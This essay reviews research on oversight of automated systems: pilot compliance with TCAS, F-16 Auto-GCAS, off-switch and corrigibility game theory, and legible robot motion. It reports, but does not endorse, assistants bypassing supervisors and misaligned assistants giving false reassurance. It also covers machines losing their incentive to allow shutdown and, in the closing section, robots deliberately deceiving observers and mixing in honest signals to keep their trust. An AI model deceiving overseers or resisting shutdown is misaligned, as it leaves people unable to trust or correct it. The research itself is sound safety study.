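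The results for orders to climb or descend are harder to excuse. Pilots followed at most about a third of these, whichever method and moment the researchers chose. Most of the others responded too weakly or not at all, and under the second method only about one in twenty moved the wrong way. Above 29,000 feet, by the first method, pilots correctly followed only 4 of 28 climb orders. The common belief that pilots ignore advisories at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft would not explain that result.

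Disobeying some of the level-off orders may have done no harm. TCAS typically issues them when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level, 1,000 feet away. The pilot knows the aircraft is about to level off, whereas TCAS calculates the risk from how fast the two aircraft are closing. Many people in aviation believe that pilots often wait to level off until they reach the assigned altitude, and the figures are consistent with this. If so, these pilots are using information that TCAS lacks, but they are relying on the aircraft to level off as planned.

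Michalski and Drozdowski say that their study is "not well placed to determine directly" whether the poor compliance made flying less safe, but they also conclude that following advisories increases the vertical distance between aircraft. The evidence for that conclusion is thin. In close encounters with descend orders, the average vertical gap was 407 feet for the four aircraft whose pilots followed the order and 60 feet for the two that went the opposite way. For orders to stop climbing, the gap was larger when pilots did the opposite, at 872 feet compared with 615 feet when they complied. Those aircraft often came closest long after the advisory, so its effect was hard to separate from that of later events.

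The radar data also updated only every four seconds, which is a large uncertainty for a test made at eight seconds. They cannot show why a pilot responded weakly, because distrust, surprise, gentle use of the controls and a deliberate decision to wait would all look much the same.

### Rules, screens and autopilots

Three months after Überlingen, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow advisories even when a controller disagrees. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004), a study for EUROCONTROL, lists this among 19 recommendations. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. The rule is easy to adopt, and pilots no longer have to choose between the controller and the advisory, as the Tupolev's instructor had to do in a few seconds. It also removes most of the protection that a sceptical pilot could offer against a bad advisory. The BFU accepted this because the pilot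 "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". EUROCONTROL's radar data come from long after the rule changed, so making advisories binding has evidently not been enough to produce prompt, full responses.

Another remedy is to show the advisory to the controller. In 2002 the controller learned of an advisory only if a pilot reported it. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory, and the crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. The BFU recommended sending advisories to the ground automatically. Aircraft now transmit them, which made EUROCONTROL's study possible, but whether the controller sees them depends on each centre's equipment and procedures.

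Such a display might have saved the Tupolev, but the controller would have had to notice the advisory very quickly and stay silent. The Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the times in the BFU's report imply that one refresh came about four seconds after the advisories, three seconds before he repeated his order to descend. The BFU also recommended radar updates at least every eight seconds, which would help. However, a display would still show only what TCAS had told the crew to do, so a controller who assumed that the crew was complying could be wrong.

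The third remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory, which Airbus introduced on the A380 in 2009. This addresses slow and weak responses, which are most of the problem in the radar data, and pilots can still disconnect the autopilot. It might not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The Tupolev's pilot switched off the autopilot's control of pitch in the same second that the climb advisory sounded, because he was already obeying the controller.

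### A fighter that recovers by itself

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its operational F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which flies the escape manoeuvre without waiting for the pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Sometimes they have fainted in a hard turn and cannot respond to a spoken warning.

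Auto-GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system flies the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot.

The system waits until a pilot would have only a fraction of a second left to react. This delay makes it acceptable to people who fly low on purpose. The designers' aims, in order of priority, were to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. A system that intervened five seconds earlier would interrupt many pilots who were about to pull up anyway. By the last moment, nearly all of those pilots have pulled up, and most of the aircraft still heading for the ground are in trouble. In the terms of the first section's example, waiting removes most of the right actions that look wrong. However,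 it also leaves nobody time to review the system's decision.

The pilot gets a very brief warning. Two chevrons appear on the head-up display and move towards each other as the ground gets closer, and the recovery begins when they meet. The display doesn't show the reason for the recovery, but a pilot who knows the system hardly needs one. An alert pilot who sees the chevrons converging can pull up before the system acts.

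The designers let pilots override the recovery, but even a short override could be dangerous. If a pilot's input interrupts the pull-up for just 0.3 seconds, an F-16 diving steeply at 500 knots loses more than 200 feet in that time, and its nose points down for longer. A partial override can be worse than none, as it was at Nagoya, which is a good reason to limit what a pilot's input can do during a recovery.

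Lyons and colleagues interviewed test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016). The pilots' trust depended on the near absence of needless recoveries, on a manoeuvre that resembled what they would have flown themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. These pilots were specialists with an unusually close view of the testing. Ho and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) and found that they also generally trusted the system, with some healthy scepticism, and that news of pilots it had saved increased their trust.

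The interviews with operational pilots also raised a concern that the chevrons might change how people fly. For example, a pilot could start using them to judge how low it is safe to go. Flight data would be needed to show whether this happens.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with saving about ten F-16s. The best-known case is from 2016, when a student pilot training in Arizona fainted in a hard turn. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. Unlike with most interventions, it is fairly clear what would have happened without this one, because the system acts only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot was unconscious for much of the dive.

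This success probably provides little evidence about how far to trust systems with open-ended tasks, such as an AI agent that writes software or manages someone's files. Auto-GCAS guards against one danger with one manoeuvre, and a terrain map shows where the danger is. Testers can fly at the same ridge repeatedly. Nobody has an equivalent map of every file that an agent should not delete, and the last safe moment to stop the agent may pass before anyone can recognise it.

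The narrow task does not fully explain Auto-GCAS's success, because TCAS also has a narrow task and has been heavily tested, yet pilots often follow its orders late or weakly. TCAS advice works best when two crews cooperate, and a controller who cannot see the advice may contradict it. Auto-GCAS needs no cooperation, and from the start its designers treated needless recoveries as failures to be measured and reduced. Designers of more general systems could do the same, but they would first need a way to tell which of their systems' interventions had been needless.

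## A game in which the assistant knows something the supervisor does not

F-16 pilots can override Auto-GCAS because its designers chose to allow it. A more capable machine might be able to disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game with one person, one robot and one decision to show when a machine built to serve a person would do better by leaving the switch alone.

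### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$, which may be negative. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and then the person either lets it act or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff, because the robot's goal is whatever is best for the person.

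Suppose the robot gives the action a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 7. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. The two are equal only if the robot already knows whether the action is good or bad. Otherwise the robot gains by leaving the off switch working, even if it is fairly confident.

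The benefit of waiting depends on the person choosing well. If the person in the example chooses wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7 - 10e$, which beats acting at once only when $e$ is below 30%, the robot's chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car may well have a fault, but the child can't judge whether it does, so the car shouldn't give the child an off switch.

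### When the assistant knows more

The person in this game knows exactly what the action is worth, so nothing the robot has seen could change her mind. Real supervisors often lack facts that could change theirs, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen when they could not hear TCAS telling the other aircraft to descend. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the person and her AI assistant their own partial views of the state of the world. The assistant then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the person decides. Both still receive the same payoff, which depends on the true state and on whether the action goes ahead.

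If the person's observations already include everything useful in the assistant's, the assistant can always wait without losing anything, even if neither knows the whole truth. If the assistant's observations include everything useful in the person's, it never needs to wait. The cases are difficult when each side knows something the other doesn't.

In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields 0.

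| Payoff if the code runs | Old-version code | New-version code |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

New code crashes an old computer, while old code merely fails on a new one.

Suppose the assistant always waits. The person can go only by her own version. On 1.0, running the code is worth $(3 - 5)/2 = -1$ on average, so she stops it. On 2.0 it is worth $(-1 + 5)/2 = 2$, so she approves. The average payoff is

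$$\frac{0 + 0 - 1 + 5}{4} = 1$$

Her decisions are reasonable, but two of the four are wrong. Stopping old code on the old computer is a false alarm that loses 3, and letting old code run on the new computer is a wrong approval that loses 1.

The assistant does better by running old code without asking and waiting only when it has new code. Old code then earns 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. With new code, the person's decisions are right on both versions. The average rises to

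$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}$$

Without messages, no other plan does as well. So even when a person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's interests, the best assistant sometimes bypasses her, and this leaves her better off.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which an assistant of this general type will shut down when it should. The file-deletion game violates two of them: that the person never requests an unneeded shutdown, and that the assistant knows what she has observed.

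### What an announcement is worth

The following calculation is not in Garber and colleagues' paper but uses only their table. If the assistant always waits and truthfully says which code it has, the person decides correctly in all four cases, and the average payoff is $(3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2$. The gain of 1/4 over acting alone comes entirely from keeping old code off the new computer, since acting alone had already removed the false alarm.

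Suppose that each announcement reduces the payoff by $c$, perhaps through delay or demands on attention. Announcing every time yields $2 - c$, so it beats acting alone only when $c$ is below 1/4. Under another convention, the assistant announces only old code, and silence means new code. The assistant then makes an announcement in half the cases, which raises the limit on $c$ to 1/2.

The person's time matters too. If each approval request costs $w$, announcing and waiting every time yields $2 - c - w$, while acting alone on old code yields $7/4 - w/2$. Announcing is then better only when

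$$c + \frac{w}{2} < \frac{1}{4}$$

The person could instead tell the assistant which version her computer runs, and the assistant could then decide alone and earn the same 2. So the payoffs give no reason to prefer an assistant that explains itself over a well-informed one that doesn't ask, and any such reason has to come from doubts about the assistant.

### More messages, less waiting

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that can send more messages can end up leaving fewer decisions to the person. Their example is abstract, but it can be read as three kinds of code and four kinds of computer. With the payoffs they print, waiting less only ties with always waiting. Changing three numbers in the last column from −1, −1 and +1 to −2, −2 and +3 makes waiting less the better choice. The table shows this corrected version, rescaled so that all twelve combinations are equally likely.

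| Payoff if the code runs | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Computer 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Computer 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the assistant should always wait. The person approves only on computer 4, and the payoffs add up to 30 over the twelve cases. Running code 3 without asking would lower the total to 29.

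When the assistant can choose between two messages, its best plan is to use one for code 1 and the other for code 2, and to run code 3 without asking, for a total of 39. If it waited every time, one message would have to cover two kinds of code. The person would then make worse decisions about both, and the total would be 38 at most. With a third message, each kind of code has its own, and the assistant can go back to always waiting, for a total of 43.

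So the assistant waits in every case, then in two-thirds of cases, then in every case again. In the original example, codes 1 and 2 can be as rare as we like, so the assistant with two messages may hardly ever wait.

Better information for the person can have the same effect. In another variant, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When she sees only the first digit, the best assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited.

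When the assistant and supervisor share goals and both play optimally, extra messages never reduce the payoff. But a designer who adds a short status message, expecting the assistant to defer more, may find that it defers less. Deferring is guaranteed not to lower the payoff only when the messages can convey everything the assistant has observed. Garber and colleagues built their examples to prove that the effect exists and leave open whether such cases are common.

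### Obeying mistaken orders

An override is a kind of order, and people sometimes give mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows her own preferences but sometimes gives orders that don't serve them, usually when the mistake does little harm. The robot has to infer her preferences from her orders, and it decides each time whether to obey.

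The best robot obeys all her orders if they are always best for her. When she sometimes gets them wrong, a robot that has learned her preferences can recognise some of her mistakes and do better by disobeying. The less reliable she is, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders are poorer evidence of her preferences. With a correct model of those preferences, it ends up obeying only the orders that are best for her.

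A wrong model of the person's preferences can reverse this. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to slow down because her dog gets carsick, but the car's model of her preferences covers only arrival time and fuel. Under that model the order looks like a mistake, so the car speeds up again. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than one that obeyed every order.

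Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards obedience, and they offer a way for a robot to detect that its model is too simple. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of what they are, but checks whether it would have followed each one if that order were its only evidence about the person. A robot using their preferred method of inference should find that it would have followed nearly all of them. If it would have rejected many, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped the robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

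### Keeping the last word

The assistant in the file-deletion game was right to run old code without asking, because it had the correct payoffs. An assistant with the wrong payoffs would do the same calculation with the same confidence, and a supervisor would find it hard to tell whether an assistant acting alone is right or has only calculated that it is. This is the main reason to let the person decide, even if the result is sometimes worse. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, so the plan that maximises it may not be the one they would want.

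In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an assistant with five ranked priorities: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain in the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an assistant always waits in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, whatever each side knows and however unreliable the person is.

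Without messages, an assistant that always waits would earn 1 instead of 7/4 in the file-deletion game, a loss of 3/4. But Nayebi's version of the game includes messages. Telling the person which code it has would help with the task without violating any higher priority, so the best assistant of this kind would do so and earn the full 2. In this game, being able to send a truthful message without a penalty removes the whole loss from leaving the decision to the person.

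Nayebi also proves that an assistant can defer perfectly and still do harm on average. To rule that out, he has to assume that the person stops every action that looks worse to her than a shutdown, given what she has seen and heard. Many of the pilots and controllers in the earlier sections did not meet that standard.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue from the other direction that a useful machine must sometimes refuse. One of their examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" while a driver is running a red light. They want the machine to give reasons for every refusal and the user to be able to overrule some refusals, in certain cases by accepting liability. The user can overrule an objection that a command is illegal, unethical or dangerous to the user, but not an objection that it would endanger others, because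 bystanders have not consented to the risk.

This is a position paper, and its scheme has gaps. The general rule lets users accept risks to themselves, but the discussion of the guide dog gives the owner no right to insist. The paper also accepts that machines are sometimes wrong, but offers no remedy when a robot refuses because it has mistakenly detected a bystander. Requiring the robot to give reasons would at least show the operator what the mistake was.

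An honest reason may also lead the person to stop the machine. Some definitions of safe shutdown forbid a machine to cause its own shutdown, but an assistant that has to announce dangers needs to be free to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement because encouraging a shutdown may be right when continuing would be catastrophic.

### Costly questions and repeated rounds

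Garber and colleagues assume that asking the person is free and that the game lasts for one round. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, relaxes both assumptions. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. To her, the grab is worth

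$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

so she would let it go ahead. Asking her costs 100. If she treats the question as routine, it won't change her decision, so the robot saves the 100 and the stack topples. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the question itself is the warning, and she stops the grab.

A request for approval can therefore alert the supervisor to a problem, but only if the robot doesn't make the same request when everything is fine. The example is somewhat artificial because the robot can only carry out its plan or ask about it, whereas a real robot could also drop the plan.

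Over many rounds, the operator may learn about the hazard from toppled stacks. The robot can also ask before she has learned to respond, accepting a loss of 100 now so that she takes its later questions seriously. Asking early is worthwhile if the robot thinks she is likely enough to want to stop the grab, and if future rounds matter enough. A stop in Tong's model lasts only one round, so the model leaves out the future work that a permanent shutdown would prevent. Losing that work is one of the main reasons a machine might resist being switched off.

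### When the goals differ

Shared goals also keep the messages truthful, since a false one would hurt both sides. Suppose instead that the assistant in the file-deletion game benefits whenever its code runs, much as a system trained to win approval might. It could claim every time that the code suits the person's computer. If she believes this, she approves in all four cases, and her average payoff is

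$$\frac{3 - 5 - 1 + 5}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This is half of what she would earn if the assistant waited in silence, and a quarter of what she would earn if it made an honest announcement. If she knows about the assistant's incentive, she can ignore the message and earn 1 again, but then a true message would not help her either.

Several earlier conclusions no longer hold in this case. The machine no longer has a general reason to leave its off switch working, because the person may stop actions that serve its own goals. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's error is enough to remove that reason, since a machine that considers the wrong set of possible goals may have no incentive to obey a shutdown command. The person also can't assume that she benefits when the assistant acts without asking, because the figure of 7/4 depended on the assistant choosing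 in her interest.

Extra communication can now also leave her worse off. This can happen even when the assistant is on her side, if an opponent is listening. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender who may be strong or weak, and an assistant that knows which and can reveal it publicly. When the defender is strong, the assistant reveals it to deter an attack. The attacker can then take silence as a sign of weakness, and on average the defender does worse than with no assistant. The assistant could avoid this by committing in advance to reveal nothing, but once it sees that the defender is strong, it has a reason to break the commitment.

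Nayebi's proof that the assistant defers works for any task payoff within fixed bounds, so the assistant would still wait for the person even if its task goal differed from hers. It also would not give the false reassurance, because it ranks truthfulness above the task. Both behaviours require an assistant that actually has those priorities in that order, and Nayebi leaves training one to better data and generalisation.

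## Robot arms that show their goal through movement

In the file-deletion game, the assistant could tell the person which code it had. A robot arm usually sends no messages, but people working beside it watch where it moves and guess what it is about to pick up. If they guess wrong, they may stop an arm that was reaching for the right object.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) pointed out that predictable and legible movement depend on opposite inferences. Movement is predictable when it follows the path an observer expects because she already knows the goal. It is legible when she doesn't yet know the goal but can infer it from the path she sees.

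Movement can be predictable without being legible, that is, without making the goal clear early, though roboticists had often assumed that the two went together. Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot hand reaches straight for the one on the right. Anyone who knew the goal would expect this path, but for much of the reach the hand could just as well be heading for the other bottle. If the hand first swings out to the right, the path is odd but the goal is clear much earlier.

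### How an observer infers the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Every path $\xi$ has a cost $C$, which could simply be its length, and the observer's probability for a path to goal $G$ falls exponentially with that cost:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-C[\xi]}$$

The cheapest path to a goal is therefore the most predictable one.

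To infer the goal, the observer has only the path so far, from the start $S$ to the current point $Q$. Let $V_G(X)$ be the lowest cost of getting from a point $X$ to the goal $G$. Dragan and Srinivasa apply Bayes' rule, with an approximation that lets the cheapest way of finishing the movement stand in for all the possible ways, and get

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \;\propto\; P(G)\,\exp\!\big(-\big(C[\xi_{S\to Q}] + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\big)\big)$$

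Here $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The sum inside the inner brackets is the size of the detour, which is the extra cost of reaching $G$ by way of the path so far instead of directly from the start. The bigger the detour, the less likely the observer thinks it is that $G$ is the robot's goal.

Suppose there are two equally likely goals, A and B, each at a distance of 10, and the cost is the length of the path. The robot heads straight for A. Halfway there it has covered 5, with 5 left to A and 6 to B, so the path is no detour for A and a detour of 1 for B. The observer's probability for A is

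$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 73\%$$

Now suppose the path bows away from B. At the same stage the robot has covered 5.5, with 5.2 left to A and 7.5 to B. The detours are 0.7 and 3, and the probability of A is

$$\frac{e^{-0.7}}{e^{-0.7} + e^{-3}} \approx 91\%$$

This path is about 7% longer. It is also less predictable, because someone who already knew that the goal was A would think it about half as likely as the straight path ($e^{-0.7} \approx 0.5$).

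The legibility score of a whole movement lasting time $T$ is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger for earlier moments. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest $f(t) = T - t$, which makes the first half of the movement count for three-quarters of the score.

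To generate a legible path, the software starts from the predictable one and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The robot ends up swinging away from the wrong object, and swings further when the objects are closer together, although nobody programs it to exaggerate. With three objects in a row, the clearest path to the middle one is straight, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. Near an obstacle, the legible path may pass closer to it than people expect, which a supervisor could easily take for a mistake.

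### Tests with observers

Dragan and Srinivasa compared a straight reach with an exaggerated one in videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human whose head was out of frame. Of the 432 people they recruited online, some drew the path they expected and then rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each video matched it. Others watched a single video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero.

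The exaggerated reach averaged 6.75 on this score and the straight one 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged about 2.5. The straight reach matched people's expectations better by 0.8 points on average. Both effects were small, each explaining about 2% of the variation between responses. When HERB performed the reaches, the straight one was no more predictable than the exaggerated one.

To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought HERB's large hand would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The model's cost function is supposed to describe what the observer expects, but these observers expected different things. Dragan and Srinivasa found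 in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* that letting people watch the robot beforehand made its movements more predictable, but that the benefit depended on how natural the movements were.

People watching a video also have nothing to do except guess. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes a further study in which people worked on a physical task alongside a robot. Teams did best with legible movement, next best with predictable movement, and worst with movement planned only to reach the goal without collisions. Switching from the third kind to predictable movement helped more than switching from predictable to legible movement. So if a robot's movements are currently neither predictable nor legible, making them predictable may bring most of the benefit.

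### Too much exaggeration

With the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa used for the dot, which penalises speed, swinging further from the wrong goal always raises the score, so the optimisation has no natural stopping point. Similarly, in the example with A and B, a robot on a very wide swing might have covered a distance of 9, with 8 left to A and 11.8 to B. The formula then gives A a probability of 98%, although the path is 70% longer than the straight one and most people would by then suspect a fault.

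The formula can't produce that suspicion because it includes only two explanations, A and B. The table adds a third, a fault that could produce any path. Its weight is 0.01, a made-up value, compared with 1 for a perfectly direct path to A.

| Path to A | Total length | Probability of A, no fault possible | Probability of A, fault possible | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 73% | 73% | 1% |
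| Bowed | 10.7 | 91% | 89% | 2% |
| Very wide | 17 | 98% | 8% | 91% |

A small bow still helps, but the wide swing now convinces the observer that the robot is broken.

Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this more simply, by limiting the cost of the path. They call the permitted range a *trust region* because it is where they trust their model of the observer. To test it, they made seven versions of the dot's path, one straight and the others with cost limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each of 297 people watched one version in slow motion and stopped it when they knew the goal.

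Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and the average score peaked at 40. The researchers had expected it to fall after that, but it levelled off. The distribution of scores suggests this was because, with very high limits, people tended either to answer almost immediately or to wait until the end, so the measure missed any confusion in the middle.

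They therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of the movement. People who saw the path with a limit of 40 were right more often, and more confident, than those who saw the straight path or the path with a limit of 320. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were much more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. A supervisor who believed this about a robot arm would have good reason to stop it, so exaggerating a movement to prevent false alarms could cause them instead.

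The right limit is hard to know in advance. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn it from each user or set it according to how ambiguous the scene is, but they leave the problem open.

### When exaggeration fails

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, sometimes while an experimenter ignored them and sometimes while he watched and they tried to make their choice clear. When they tried to make it clear, they slowed down, from an average of 650 milliseconds to 750, opened their hand fully earlier in the reach, and often changed how they gripped the bottle. Few exaggerated the movement by swinging their arm visibly wide.

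Kebüde and colleagues then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm, alone and in every combination, and had 30 people watch all 96 videos. The score was the fraction of the video that had played when the person correctly named the object, or 1 if the answer was wrong, so lower was better. With no cues the average was 0.53. Exaggeration alone raised it to 0.63, and all four cues together gave the best result, 0.44. Slower movements had some advantage because the score divides by the length of the video, but that can't explain why exaggeration made the score worse.

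They also summarise two earlier comparisons. In one, straight movements conveyed the goal better than curved ones. In the other, *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016), simpler movements could be as clear as exaggerated ones, depending on how human-like the robot was. That paper itself concludes that the best method varies with the arm's design and the measure of success.

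Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the flat screen contributed to their problem by giving viewers only one angle and little sense of depth. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, show how much the angle can matter. The original method in effect assumes that the observer knows exactly where the arm is, but someone sitting beside the robot may barely notice it swinging to the right. Their version projects the path and the objects onto the observer's field of view and does the same calculation there. From the side, the further bottle appears higher up, so the arm exaggerates its upward movement.

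The paper's test with a simulated arm gathered 278 responses from two viewing angles. People named the right object 20% of the time when the software did not account for their viewpoint and 44% when it did. This is a large improvement, but if people were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Exaggerated movement planned for the wrong viewpoint had misled people. The test did not include a straight reach, which might have done better than both kinds of movement.

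### Sharing control of the arm

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied people who, unlike these observers, could intervene. The system is meant for people with motor impairments who steer a robot arm with a joystick. The software infers which object the person wants and helps move the arm towards it. If the person lets go, the arm carries on alone. But when two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the person can't tell whether the software has inferred the right one, and so keeps steering. Liu and colleagues therefore made the assistance legible, meaning that the arm's movement shows which object the software has inferred.

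The first test, done on a screen with 20 people, paused each trial halfway. With ordinary assistance, people thought the robot had understood them in 38% of trials and correctly named the object it had inferred in 54%. Both figures rose to 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with strongly legible assistance. Some people found the strongest version too assertive and preferred the moderate one.

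Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but made the average reach 12% longer, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Much of the saved effort would probably have gone into correcting an arm that was already moving towards the right box. This is about the closest robotics research has come to showing that a signal given through movement can reduce unnecessary intervention.

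Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. In principle, legible movement should expose the mistake sooner. But as the system becomes more confident and gets closer to the object, it also gives the person less control, reducing the weight given to joystick input from 60% to as little as 20%. A person might then see the error early but struggle to correct it, somewhat like the first officer at Nagoya, who pushed against an autopilot that was still on. Without a test of this case, it is unknown whether the saving in effort comes with more wrong approvals.

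A screen could show which object the software has inferred without slowing the arm down. Liu and colleagues object that displays need extra hardware and divide people's attention between the task and the screen. The worry about attention is reasonable, given that the Nagoya crew seem not to have noticed their indicator for the moving stabiliser. But Liu and colleagues compared legible movement only with ordinary movement, so their experiments don't show that legible movement is better than a display. A light projected onto the chosen box might divide attention much less than a screen, because the person is probably looking there already. It would also need no assumptions about which path the person expects.

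A signal has to tell the observer something they don't already know. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a robot came the other way. People rated a robot that moved to make its destination clear 4.6 out of 9 for competence, no better than one that made no attempt to signal (5.1). They could already see that it was going to the far end, but they needed to know which side it would pass on. Two versions that signalled a side, and adapted it to where the person was walking, scored about 5.7. A version that signalled a side chosen at random in advance scored 5.1, so a clear signal did little good when the plan was unhelpful.

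In a second study, also with 45 people, Goyal and colleagues found that legible movement still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

### Using the same mathematics to deceive

The formula that helps a robot reveal its goal can also help it hide that goal. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses the same formula for the observer's beliefs but minimises the probability of the true goal. With two goals, this means maximising the probability of the wrong one. In the example with A and B, a robot bound for A could take the mirror image of the bowed path, and halfway through the observer would be 91% sure that it was going to B. The deception would add more distance than the honest signal, because the robot would still have 7.5 units to go at that point, making its whole path at least 30% longer than the straight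 one.

In a test of a real arm's movements with 120 people, the deceptive reach fooled far more of them than a straight one. Some still believed the arm was reaching for the wrong bottle even as it turned away from it. One wrote that the robot was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening". When an odd movement is correct, a supervisor needs to be willing to find an innocent explanation for it, but here that willingness helped the robot deceive people.

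Dragan and colleagues also had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before the robot reached it. After two honest practice rounds, the robot deceived them. Seven thought it had done so on purpose. Of the other five, three blamed the arm's mechanics and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. Players then rated the robot as less trustworthy, and some said they trusted it less even though it had kept to the rules.

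People can learn to distrust misleading movements if they see the outcomes. In the last experiment, 51 people each saw six movements by a dot, guessed the goal halfway through, and then saw where the dot really went. A dot that always pointed to the wrong goal fooled everyone the first time but far fewer people by the sixth. The most successful strategy overall was to deceive in the first round and then choose at random between deceiving and signalling honestly, because the honest rounds kept people believing the signal.

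This is a problem for a supervisor who relies on a system's record, because a run of accurate signals can make a later false one more convincing. She may also learn more slowly than these participants, because she will not always see how an action would have ended, especially if she stopped it. A movement must at least finish at the real goal, whereas a projected light or a line of text need not match the movement at all. The reliability of both kinds of signal depends on whoever chose what the robot should optimise.

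Some deception is harmless, and people may even enjoy it. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) describes a robot that teases people with trick handovers, as Turkish ice cream sellers do, and reports that the teasing had both good and bad effects on people's experience.

### Odd paths to a known goal

An observer can learn only the robot's goal from its movement, even if the movement is perfectly legible and not meant to deceive. If only one goal is possible, the formula always gives it a probability of 100%, so even an absurd path gets a perfect legibility score. Redmond was in this situation at move 37 because he already knew that AlphaGo was trying to win.

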